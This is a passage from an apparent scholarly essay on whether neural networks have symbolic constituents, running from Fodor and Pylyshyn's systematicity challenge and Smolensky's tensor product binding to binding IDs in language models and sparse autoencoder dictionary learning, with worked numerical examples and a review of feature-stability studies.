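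Even a rule that matches a network's outputs perfectly does not show which parts of the network produce those outputs. A single threshold unit can compute "at least 2 of A, B and C". So can a network with three hidden units, one for each pair of inputs, and an output unit that turns on if any of them is active. The same rule describes both networks. In the second network, silencing the hidden unit for A and B causes errors only when A and B are active without C, but no part of the rule corresponds to that unit.

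## Symbolic structure in distributed patterns

Rules extracted from a network can match its answers without corresponding to any of its parts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that a theory of the mind needs more than matching answers. Their 1988 paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that complex thoughts are built from symbols, and that these symbols are physically present in the brain whenever someone has the thought and help to cause what that person thinks next.

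### The systematicity challenge

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence is that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. They compare this to language. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, because each entry is learned separately. The native speaker can form both because they know that *John* and *the girl* are noun phrases, and that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn think thoughts are systematic for the same reason, because they too are built from constituents.

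Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from A&B. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The rule works for any P and Q, however long. In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label contains an A, and the machine would run the same way with different labels. They add that spreading a node over many units makes no difference, because a pattern can have many units and still have no meaningful parts.

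A network could instead represent *John loves Mary* by the set of features John-subject, loves and Mary-object. But then *John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally* has the same six features as *John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary*. This is the same binding problem that arises with coloured shapes. More specific features, such as "subject of loving Mary", would distinguish the two sentences, but a network would need about as many of them as a language has sentences.

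Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a classical machine, as silicon circuits do. *Systematicity redux* puts their challenge as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of cognition, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a classical system, it is not an alternative to the classical theory.

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that the argument is flawed because none of its steps exempts networks that implement classical machines. If the argument worked, those networks couldn't have meaningful constituents either, and everyone agrees that they can. He locates the mistake in the step from single units to patterns over many units. A pattern can lack meaningful constituents, but it doesn't have to. This leaves open how a network could have them without implementing a classical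 machine.

### Symbols as approximations

Paul Smolensky rejected both sides of the dilemma in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He proposed that the units of a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, and that whole patterns of activity stand for the concepts. On this view, a theory stated in symbols is approximately true of the patterns, much as classical mechanics is approximately true of a world that obeys quantum mechanics, but exact predictions require a description of the units.

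How good the approximation is depends on the task. A symbolic program describes quite precisely what a beginner does when following a memorized rule step by step. But no list of rules exactly captures fluent speech, because many constraints act on it at once. Smolensky concedes that if a symbolic program completely and exactly described such intuitive skills, connectionist models would merely implement that program, and his research programme would have failed.

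### Binding fillers to roles

The sentences *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John* contain the same words. Suppose the pattern for John is (2, 1) and the pattern for Mary is (1, 3). A network that simply adds up the patterns of the people involved gets (3, 4) for both sentences. (The verb is the same in both, so the example leaves it out.)

The solution in Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, is to give each role a pattern as well. John and Mary are the *fillers* of two roles, lover and loved. To bind a filler to a role, the network uses one unit for every pair of a filler element and a role element, and sets its activation to the product of the two. This is the outer product that stores an association in a linear associator, but here the results are activations instead of weights. The network then adds the bindings together:

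S = Σᵢ fᵢ rᵢᵀ

Let the lover role be (1, 2) and the loved role (1, 1). Two filler elements and two role elements make four binding units.

| Filler element × role element | John as lover | Mary as loved | *John loves Mary* | *Mary loves John* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 × 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 × 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The two sentences now have different patterns. To find the lover, we use the vector u = (−1, 1), whose dot product is 1 with the lover role and 0 with the loved role. Applied to the first pair of units for *John loves Mary*, it gives −3 + 5 = 2, and applied to the second pair it gives −4 + 5 = 1. Together these give (2, 1), which is John. The same vector applied to *Mary loves John* gives (1, 3), which is Mary. To find who is loved, we use the vector (2, −1) instead.

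Smolensky calls this unbinding. In general,

S uᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ (rⱼ · uᵢ) = fᵢ

because rⱼ · uᵢ is 1 for the right role and 0 for all the others. Vectors like this exist for every role exactly when the roles are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we add a third role, witness, with the pattern (2, 3). This is the sum of the lover and loved roles, so John as witness gives the units 4, 6, 2 and 3, and so does *John loves John*. No readout can then tell a witness from a narcissist.

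A simpler readout multiplies the units by the role's own pattern. For the lover in *John loves Mary* this gives (13, 14), which is five times John plus three times Mary. The unwanted Mary component is the linear associator's crosstalk, with roles in place of inputs. For the loved role the readout gives (8, 9), which is three times John plus twice Mary, so the wrong person dominates. With random role patterns of length 1 and N elements, the expected size of each intrusion, relative to the correct filler, is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.08 for a hundred elements. Smolensky calculates that the expected intrusions together become as large as the correct filler at about 13 bindings. This figure is pessimistic, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. Exact unbinding could handle a hundred independent roles in the same space.

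Superposing whole sentences can also make different pairs of sentences indistinguishable. The patterns for *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John* add up to unit values of 6, 9, 8 and 12, and so do the patterns for *John loves John* and *Mary loves Mary*. This happens whatever vectors represent the people and roles, because both pairs contain the same four bindings. Recording which binding belongs to which sentence would require further roles, and each level of nesting multiplies the number of units. With 50 filler elements and 10 role elements, a simple structure needs 500 units, and binding it to another 10-element role needs 5,000.

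Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist schemes for structured data are special cases of his own. In NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English, the roles are seven letter positions. Each position has a separate group of input units, which amounts to giving each role its own unit. In the past-tense model, a sound's role is its immediate context, so the sequence *aba* consists of *a* between the start and *b*, *b* between two *a*'s, and *a* between *b* and the end. This scheme suits English verbs, whose endings depend on neighbouring sounds, but it can't distinguish three *a*'s in a row from four.

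### Separable constituents in shared units

All four binding units help to represent both John and Mary. If damage sets the second unit for *John loves Mary* to zero, the readout for the lover changes from (2, 1) to (−3, 1) and the readout for the loved changes from (1, 3) to (6, 3). A researcher who silenced units one at a time would find no unit that represented only John.

But the constituents separate when we describe the same activations in other coordinates. Unbinding both roles turns the four numbers 3, 5, 4 and 5 into 2 and 1 for the lover and 1 and 3 for the loved, and neither pair depends on the other person. No information is lost, because the original numbers can be calculated from the new ones. This is a change of basis, like the rotation that separates two features mixed across two units, and it links the description of the network by units to the description by concepts. Failing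 to find separate parts among the units is therefore weak evidence of integration.

Smolensky notes that linear networks, in which every unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, behave the same way with local and distributed versions of the same representation, which differ only in their coordinates, with a few qualifications. Damage and ordinary learning rules still affect the two versions differently, because they act on individual units and weights. Non-linear units also break the equivalence. If no unit in the example can go above 4, the pattern for *John loves Mary* becomes 3, 4, 4 and 4, and unbinding the lover gives (1, 0) instead of John. For *John loves John*, the capped pattern gives (0, 1). The readout for the lover now depends on who is loved, although the lover is John in both sentences.

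With such a cap, a theory that mentions only John, Mary and their roles no longer predicts exactly what the network does. In this precise sense, symbolic descriptions are approximations, as Smolensky claimed. The cap also makes the representations of John and Mary depend on each other, and this dependence could integrate the system.

### Whether the constituents are causes

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that tensor products do not have constituents in the way sentences do. When you write *John loves Mary*, the word *John* is on the page and a machine can react to it. When the binding units have activations of 3, 5, 4 and 5, the pattern for John as lover (2, 4, 1 and 2) isn't active anywhere. It is one of infinitely many sets of numbers that we could subtract from the total. Only the actual activations have effects, so on this view the constituents can't explain what the network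 does next.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted the architecture to guarantee systematicity. A modeller can build a network that represents *John loves Mary* but not *Mary loves John*, so the architecture alone doesn't explain why people can think both thoughts. This objection applies equally to classical machines. Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation assumes that the same noun phrases can appear on either side of the verb, but a programmer could write a classical grammar in which *John* is only a subject.

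Tim van Gelder answered the causal objection by distinguishing two ways in which a representation can be compositional. In *concatenative* compositionality, the whole literally contains its parts, as a written sentence contains words. *Functional* compositionality requires only reliable general procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. For example, give John the number 2 and Mary the number 3, and code a sentence as 2 to the power of the lover's number times 3 to the power of the loved one's number. *John loves Mary* is 2² × 3³ = 108, and *Mary loves John* is 2³ × 3² = 72. Anyone can recover the people by factorizing, though neither name's number is written anywhere in 108. Tensor products with independent roles are functionally compositional too. (In *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990), van Gelder had denied that superposed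 representations could be symbolic, and the distinction explains how they can still have structure.)

A critic can accept all this and still argue that the parts affect processing only after the network has extracted them, so the network is following the classical procedure with an unusual storage format. Chalmers designed an experiment to test whether a network could use the structure without extracting the parts.

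He used a recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), Jordan Pollack's design for storing trees and lists in patterns of fixed size. The network had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units, and learned to reproduce its input. The input consisted of three patterns of 13 numbers each, which the hidden layer compressed into one pattern of 13. Because the compressed pattern is the same size as each input pattern, it can be used as an input when encoding a larger structure. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1992), in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*, contrast this with a list in the programming language Lisp, where a program has to remove the first three elements before it can test the fourth.

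Chalmers's sentences had the form *John loves Michael* or *Michael is loved by John*, with five possible words in each position, which made 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The RAAM learned to encode and decode all 250. A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, then learned to turn the compressed pattern of an active sentence into that of its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. When he decoded its outputs with the RAAM, all 50 were the correct passive. A network trained to turn passives into actives also got every new sentence right.

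The second network never unpacks a sentence into words, so this is a real but small counterexample to the claim that only explicit tokens can support such operations. The RAAM had already learned the 50 test sentences, so only their transformation was new. Each word had also appeared in each of its positions in about 15 of the 75 training pairs, on average. The experiment therefore tests new combinations of familiar words in familiar positions. It doesn't test whether the network could handle a name as the object after training on it only as the subject, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether the models proposed by then, including those of Chalmers, Pollack and Smolensky, really met the challenge.

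The tensor product example shows how an operation on the whole pattern can respect its structure. Take each pair of binding units, (a, b), and replace it with (a, 3a − b). For *John loves Mary*, (3, 5) becomes (3, 4) and (4, 5) becomes (4, 7), which is the pattern for *Mary loves John*. The rule doesn't identify John or Mary. It swaps lover and loved for any two people, including people whose patterns are new to the network, because it turns each role's pattern into the other's. We have to mention the roles to explain why this rule reverses sentences and a slightly different rule produces nonsense.

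### Recovering the structure of trained networks

Smolensky built his representations by hand. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), Tom McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky tested whether trained networks develop anything similar. They trained recurrent networks to compress a sequence of digits into one vector and then reproduce the sequence from it. For each sequence, they built a tensor product using a proposed set of roles, such as "third from the left", and adjusted the filler and role patterns to match the network's own vector as closely as possible. They then gave this approximation to the network's decoder. If the decoder still produced the right digits, the approximation had kept the information needed for decoding.

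With suitable roles, the imitations worked well for networks that read sequences in order and for those that processed them as trees. For four existing models that had learned to encode natural sentences, however, a bag of words, which records the words and ignores their order, imitated the models' vectors almost as well as any more structured scheme. Whether a network develops roles evidently depends on its training, and the tasks these four learned may not have required much structure.

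This method requires the researcher to guess the roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2020), Paul Soulos and colleagues trained a second network to find the roles. They analysed a recurrent network that had learned SCAN, a task in which commands like *jump twice* become sequences of actions. The tensor products they found closely matched the network's encodings. When they edited the encodings by replacing one word's contribution in its role with another's, the network's actions changed as the analysis predicted.

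The same kind of edit works in the four-unit example. To replace John as the lover with Bill, whose pattern is (0, 2), we subtract John's pattern from Bill's, which gives (−2, 1), bind the difference to the lover role and add the result to the units. All four units change, from 3, 5, 4 and 5 to 1, 1, 5 and 7, but unbinding now gives Bill as the lover and still gives Mary as the loved.

I think edits like these answer the causal objection in its most interesting form, which is that a constituent spread over shared units can't have an effect of its own. Changing one constituent while leaving the others alone changes the behaviour in the way one would expect from its meaning. The edits don't show that the constituent exists as a separate physical token. If Fodor and McLaughlin's notion of a cause requires such a token by definition, no experiment on superposed patterns could meet that requirement.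 The edits also don't settle whether the network is a classical machine underneath.

*Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013) argues that trained networks may contain symbol systems that are not visible in their wiring. The paper's network first receives a scene of two to four objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and an arbitrary label. It then receives a sentence such as *the blue pyramid is on the green block*, one sound at a time, and must identify the labelled objects the sentence refers to. It learned to do this for sentences and scenes it had not encountered before.

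To explain how, the researchers built a simpler version of the network and concluded that it binds patterns by multiplying them element by element. With a role (1, −1, 1, −1) and a filler (1, 1, −1, −1), the product is (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying by the role again gives back the filler. Binding never makes the pattern longer, as a tensor product would, but when several bindings are added together, each filler is recovered with some noise. The researchers suspected that a rival network, presented as systematic without symbols, also contained a hidden symbol system. They acknowledged that nobody had analysed its internal patterns in a way that would confirm or rule this out.

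### How language models bind entities

A language model that reads about a green square and a blue circle has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) that models add a kind of tag, called a binding ID, to the activation vectors of an entity and its attribute. *Green* and *square* get one tag, and *blue* and *circle* get another. To find the square's colour, the model retrieves the colour with the matching tag. When the researchers swapped the tags by editing the activations, the models' answers swapped too. All sufficiently large models in the two families they tested, Pythia and LLaMA, used this mechanism.

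The tags serve as roles, but the arrangement differs slightly from Smolensky's. A transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so *green* and *blue* don't have to share one set of activations. Each vector only has to superpose a word's content with its tag, which takes addition rather than an outer product. The interventions are good evidence that the tags have a causal effect on the answers, because the answers change while the words stay the same.

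*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that this account is incomplete. A model given a list of sentences like *Ann loves pie* and asked who loves pie can find Ann by her position in the list. When the list is long, this positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle. The models then rely more on two other mechanisms, one that finds Ann through the word she is bound to, *pie*, and one that uses a direct pointer to Ann. A simple causal model that combines all three mechanisms had 95 percent agreement with the language models' next-token probabilities.

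Each mechanism's contribution therefore depends on the number of pairs in the text and the position of the relevant one. By the 1993 definition, this dependence is some evidence of integration, but it is regular enough for a simple model to predict, which is what Burnston required of mechanistic explanations of context-sensitive systems.

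## Features found by dictionary learning

Dictionary learning starts with only a large sample of activation vectors, whereas experiments on roles and bindings start with a specific property to look for, such as a word's place in a sentence. The method assumes that each vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, and it estimates that list from the sample. Unlike principal component analysis, it can find more directions than the vectors have dimensions, so it may be able to separate features that overlap.

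### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most researchers do dictionary learning on language models with a sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy its input. The input is an activation vector h from the network under study, and the hidden layer is usually many times wider than h. The encoder multiplies h by a weight matrix E, adds a constant for each hidden unit and replaces negative results with zero:

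z = ReLU(E h + b)

The list z is the sparse code. It has one number for each feature, and after training most of these numbers are zero for any given input. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its number in the code and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. TopK autoencoders instead enforce sparsity by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

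Suppose h has two dimensions and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1.

| Activation vector | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−3, −4) | (0, 0, 5) | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −4) | (0, 0, 3.8) | (−2.28, −3.04) | 2.56 | 2.94 |

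The first two reconstructions are exact. The third vector is the sum of the first feature at strength 2 and the third feature at strength 5. The autoencoder misses the first feature because the two directions partly cancel. If such combinations are rare, the average loss stays low.

Reconstruction error alone could not identify the right code, because the vector (−3, −4) is also the exact sum of the three directions at strengths 3, 4 and 10. The sparsity term favours the simpler code in the table, which has a total activation of 5, compared with 17 for this alternative.

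### The Anthropic studies

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a one-layer transformer whose feedforward block has 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers chose an autoencoder over classical methods, which search for the best code for each vector, partly because a stronger search might find features that the model itself can't access. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion activation vectors and focused on one with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million samples of text.

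One of the researchers rated how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which was which. A rating above 8 meant that an item was quite easy to interpret, and a rating of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit that the block gives to its predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent.

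One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98 percent when the feature is strongly active and 25 percent when it is barely active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The feature's direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone studying the model one neuron at a time would have missed the feature.

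Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on activations from the shared vector halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images of it, although the dictionaries were trained only on text.

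The team also steered the model by fixing a feature at a chosen value and observing how the output changed. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to errors in program code. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model predict what faulty code would have printed without the error.

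A feature's name can overstate how specific the feature is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the bridge feature is active, the bridge is irrelevant to the text. This is compatible with the team's own finding that features become less specific as they become less active. A name based on the strongest examples describes when a feature matters most, but may not describe most of the text that activates it.

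### Transcoders and feature circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one place in a network, but not how the network calculates them. A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the vector that enters a feedforward block and learns to produce the vector the block adds to its output, again using only a few features at a time. Shi and colleagues group transcoders with other methods that replace part of a network's computation.

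Transcoders make connections between layers easier to describe. If feature i in an early transcoder has activation zᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the shared vector. A feature j in a later transcoder, whose encoder direction is eⱼ, then receives

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

through the direct route, ignoring normalization. The product in brackets is the same for every input, and only zᵢ changes. If it is 0.5 and zᵢ is 3, feature j receives 1.5. A fixed connection of this kind is what one would expect in a component system. But attention and the blocks in between provide other routes, and how much they contribute can depend on the rest of the text.

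A feature circuit is a graph that shows which features matter for a task and how they affect each other. For example, Samuel Marks and colleagues identified features in a small model, Pythia-70M, that help it choose between *is* and *are*. These features respond to whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Steering a feature and using it

A feature that changes a model's behaviour when researchers force it to an extreme value may still play little part in that behaviour normally. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this by setting features only to values that they take on natural text. They used pairs of prompts, one that leads to the behaviour and one that doesn't. *Installation* copies the feature's value from the first prompt into the second, and *removal* does the reverse. They report each result as a fraction of the natural difference between the prompts.

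Suppose a model declines to answer 10 percent of questions about familiar people and 80 percent of questions about unfamiliar people, a difference of 70 percentage points. If setting a feature to its value on questions about unfamiliar people raises the refusal rate for familiar people to 17 percent, the feature reproduces a tenth of the difference. If removing the feature lowers the refusal rate for unfamiliar people to 45 percent, the removal eliminates half of the difference.

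Javier Ferrando and colleagues reported that a feature in Gemma 2 2B is active when a question names an entity the model has no information about. Adding the feature's direction to the activations, scaled to about twice the length of the activation vector, made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities. Che and Li reproduced this strong steering effect. But setting the feature to values it takes naturally transferred only a small fraction of the difference between known and unknown entities, and the model declined more questions only when the feature was pushed beyond its natural range. A direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values, so the test can detect such effects.

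Che and Li also tried a simpler direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing it had a strong effect and removing it a weak one. This would be expected if other parts carry the same information, because removing one copy would then do little harm. In Gemma, removing it had more effect than installing it, which would fit a behaviour that needs several parts at once. The results don't establish either explanation.

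The agreement features from Marks and colleagues did much better. Che and Li treated all 147 of them, from six places in Pythia-70M, as one set and tested them on new nouns. Setting the features to the values they naturally take reproduced much of the difference between singular and plural subjects. Restoring those values after damage earlier in the model also recovered much of the correct behaviour. Adding the features along their decoder directions had stronger effects than a method that matched the requested feature values more closely, because later layers take the whole activation vector as input, not the autoencoder's code.

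The effects of steering also vary with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same intervention had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended one, so the text that activates a feature doesn't reliably predict its effects. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, however, that part of the problem is how researchers label features. With labels chosen by a different method, steering performed as well as LoRA, a baseline that trains small added matrices. This makes features more useful for control, but it doesn't show that the model uses them at their natural values.

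### What a dictionary leaves out or divides

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in its activations. Researchers call the unexplained part dark matter. It may be noise, rare features or structure that isn't a sum of a few directions. Larger dictionaries help, but many of their features never become active. In the dictionary of 34 million features, about 12 million were active on a sample of ten million tokens. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would need more features than the one before.

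Larger dictionaries also divide features more finely. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a general feature for scientists splitting into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. One of the dictionaries for the one-layer model has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word *the* in different contexts. Greenspan and colleagues compare splitting to a change of resolution in physics, where a coarse and a fine description of a gas can both be right. On this view, splitting isn't an error, but a researcher still has to find out which resolution, if any, matches the model's own.

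Absorption is harder to defend. A feature for words that begin with L may fail to activate on *lion* because a feature for *lion* already includes that information. The sparsity term encourages this. Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors, with g representing "begins with L" and s representing everything else about lions. The activation vector for *lion* is g + s. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature along (g + s)/√2 reproduces the vector exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The loss is lower, but the general feature now means "begins with L, except *lion*". Removing the general feature would leave the model's information about how *lion* begins intact, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent first letters in one place.

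Some features may not be single directions. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in a plane. A dictionary of three directions 120 degrees apart can produce any point in the plane, using at most two of them at a time. So can the same dictionary rotated by 60 degrees. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the two dictionaries are equally good on average, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). The model's representation therefore determines the plane but not which three directions an autoencoder finds in it.

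### Different dictionaries from different starts

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions and between their decoder directions. For a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, only 30 percent were shared. For a smaller dictionary size on Pythia 160M, 42 percent were shared, and even when they compared nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one.

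Many unshared features were easy to interpret, so meaningless features don't fully explain the instability. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model truly uses. Autoencoders with the sparsity term in the loss were more stable than TopK autoencoders. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

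Unsuitable training text can make an autoencoder's features vary more from one start to another, but it isn't the main cause. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) blame the text in *FaithfulSAE*, because an autoencoder trained on text unlike anything the model has learned might pick up features of the text instead of the model. They therefore trained autoencoders on text the model had written. For Pythia 2.8B, two starts then shared 29 percent of their features, compared with 13 percent for one set of instructions and answers. But ordinary web text did about as well as the model's own writing or better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared fraction was around 10 percent with either.

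Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a stronger defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, meaning a direction whose cosine similarity with that feature was at least 0.7. The average was about 75 percent, but most features had a match in either nearly all of the other dictionaries or almost none.

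The features that recurred across runs mattered much more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, and in a separate test removed four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing the unstable features still did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. These features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and together they occupied a similar region of activation space in every run, much as the rotated dictionaries span the same plane. The team also built new dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping the most stable ones. These reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary dictionaries.

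Stability also depends on the search method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that classical dictionary learning often finds the same directions each time, so some of the disagreement may come from the autoencoders rather than the activations. Klindt and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect a unique answer. If the variables behind the data are sparse, the task depends on all of them, and training has reached the best solution, then a classifier's activations should be a linear function of those variables, and sparse coding can recover them. The argument depends on these assumptions, and a variable that is a position on a circle would make the choice of directions arbitrary.

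### Good scores from random networks

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations and how well short descriptions predict when its features are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested whether these scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models. When they replaced the input for each token with new random noise every time the token occurred, the descriptions did little better than chance.

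A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. The word *serendipitous*, for example, is rare, and a random network can preserve some information about it through every layer, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the standard scores don't capture. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. Similarly, when Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they could make little sense of the autoencoder's features, apart from those for single tokens.

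Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the model. In one baseline, they kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction throughout training. They compared this baseline with ordinary sparse autoencoders on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random starts |
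|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about an entity and not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit on movement still leaves considerable freedom. A direction that starts perpendicular to a real feature can turn until its cosine with that feature is 0.6 while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and the encoder can learn freely. But a stricter baseline, whose directions never moved, also remained competitive, so this freedom can't fully explain why such baselines do well. The result shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features, though it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are random.

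The team also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the TopK version recovered 43 percent. The autoencoders mostly recovered the most common directions. The rarest appeared about three times in a million examples, so it is understandable that they were missed. But when every direction was equally common, the TopK version recovered 99.9 percent and the other three almost none, although those three still explained about two thirds of the variance.

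### Whether a feature is a part

Bechtel and Richardson allow a functional unit to be spread out in space, so the Arabic feature can be a part even though it is spread across 27 neurons. Two other conditions are harder to meet. Repeated searches should find roughly the same part, and the model should use it.

Features that appear in nearly every dictionary meet the first condition reasonably well. Those that don't may be arbitrary divisions of a larger part, and then the whole region of activation space they span is a better candidate for a part. Such a part is harder to name, but the definition doesn't require a part to have one dimension or a short description.

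The second condition must be checked for each feature and each behaviour. The 147 agreement features meet it as a set, which doesn't show that each one has its own function. The unknown-entity feature poorly explains why Gemma declines to answer, though it may have some other function. Even a feature that meets both conditions may belong to an integrated system if its effects change with the context.

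### Refutation, vindication or reframing

These results invite three conclusions about the connectionists' claims. One is that dictionary learning refutes them:

1. Connectionists held that a network with distributed representations has no discrete contents that anyone could name.
2. Dictionary learning finds discrete, nameable features in such networks.
3. The networks really use those features.

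The first premise fits some connectionist writing better than others. Hinton's family-tree network had units for generation and nationality, which he presented as a success. The premise is closer to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon assumed about the networks in their argument against belief, and they admitted that finding a hidden discrete code would undermine that argument. The second premise holds for many features when they are strongly active, but less well when they are weakly active. The third is true of some features and doubtful for others.

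All three premises concern activations, so even if they were true, they wouldn't settle the PDP group's boldest claim, which was that no weight or group of weights is reserved for one item. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge shows what the model represents while it processes text about the bridge. It doesn't show where in the weights the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco is stored, or whether that fact could be removed without affecting others.

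The second conclusion is that the connectionists were right all along:

1. They held that each content is a pattern over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns.
2. The features that dictionary learning finds are patterns of this kind.

The first premise is the 1986 definition of a distributed representation. The Arabic feature supports the second premise, because it is spread over many neurons and the neuron closest to it also responds to other languages. The evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet is weaker because it comes from the shared vector. No non-linear function acts on that vector's coordinates separately, so its axes have no special status, and a feature can be spread over many of them only because they are rotated relative to it.

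Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so its size is not evidence of overlap either. A dictionary with 256 features per neuron may have split a smaller number of real features into several each. Even if activations do overlap, that would confirm only the connectionists' claim about representation. Their claim about storage would need separate evidence, because items can share an activation vector without sharing weights.

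The third conclusion is that both sides were looking at the wrong parts:

1. A system can look disorganized under one division and orderly under another.
2. Neurons in language models often have no single function that people can describe.
3. Directions in activation space have such functions.
4. The right parts are therefore directions, not neurons.

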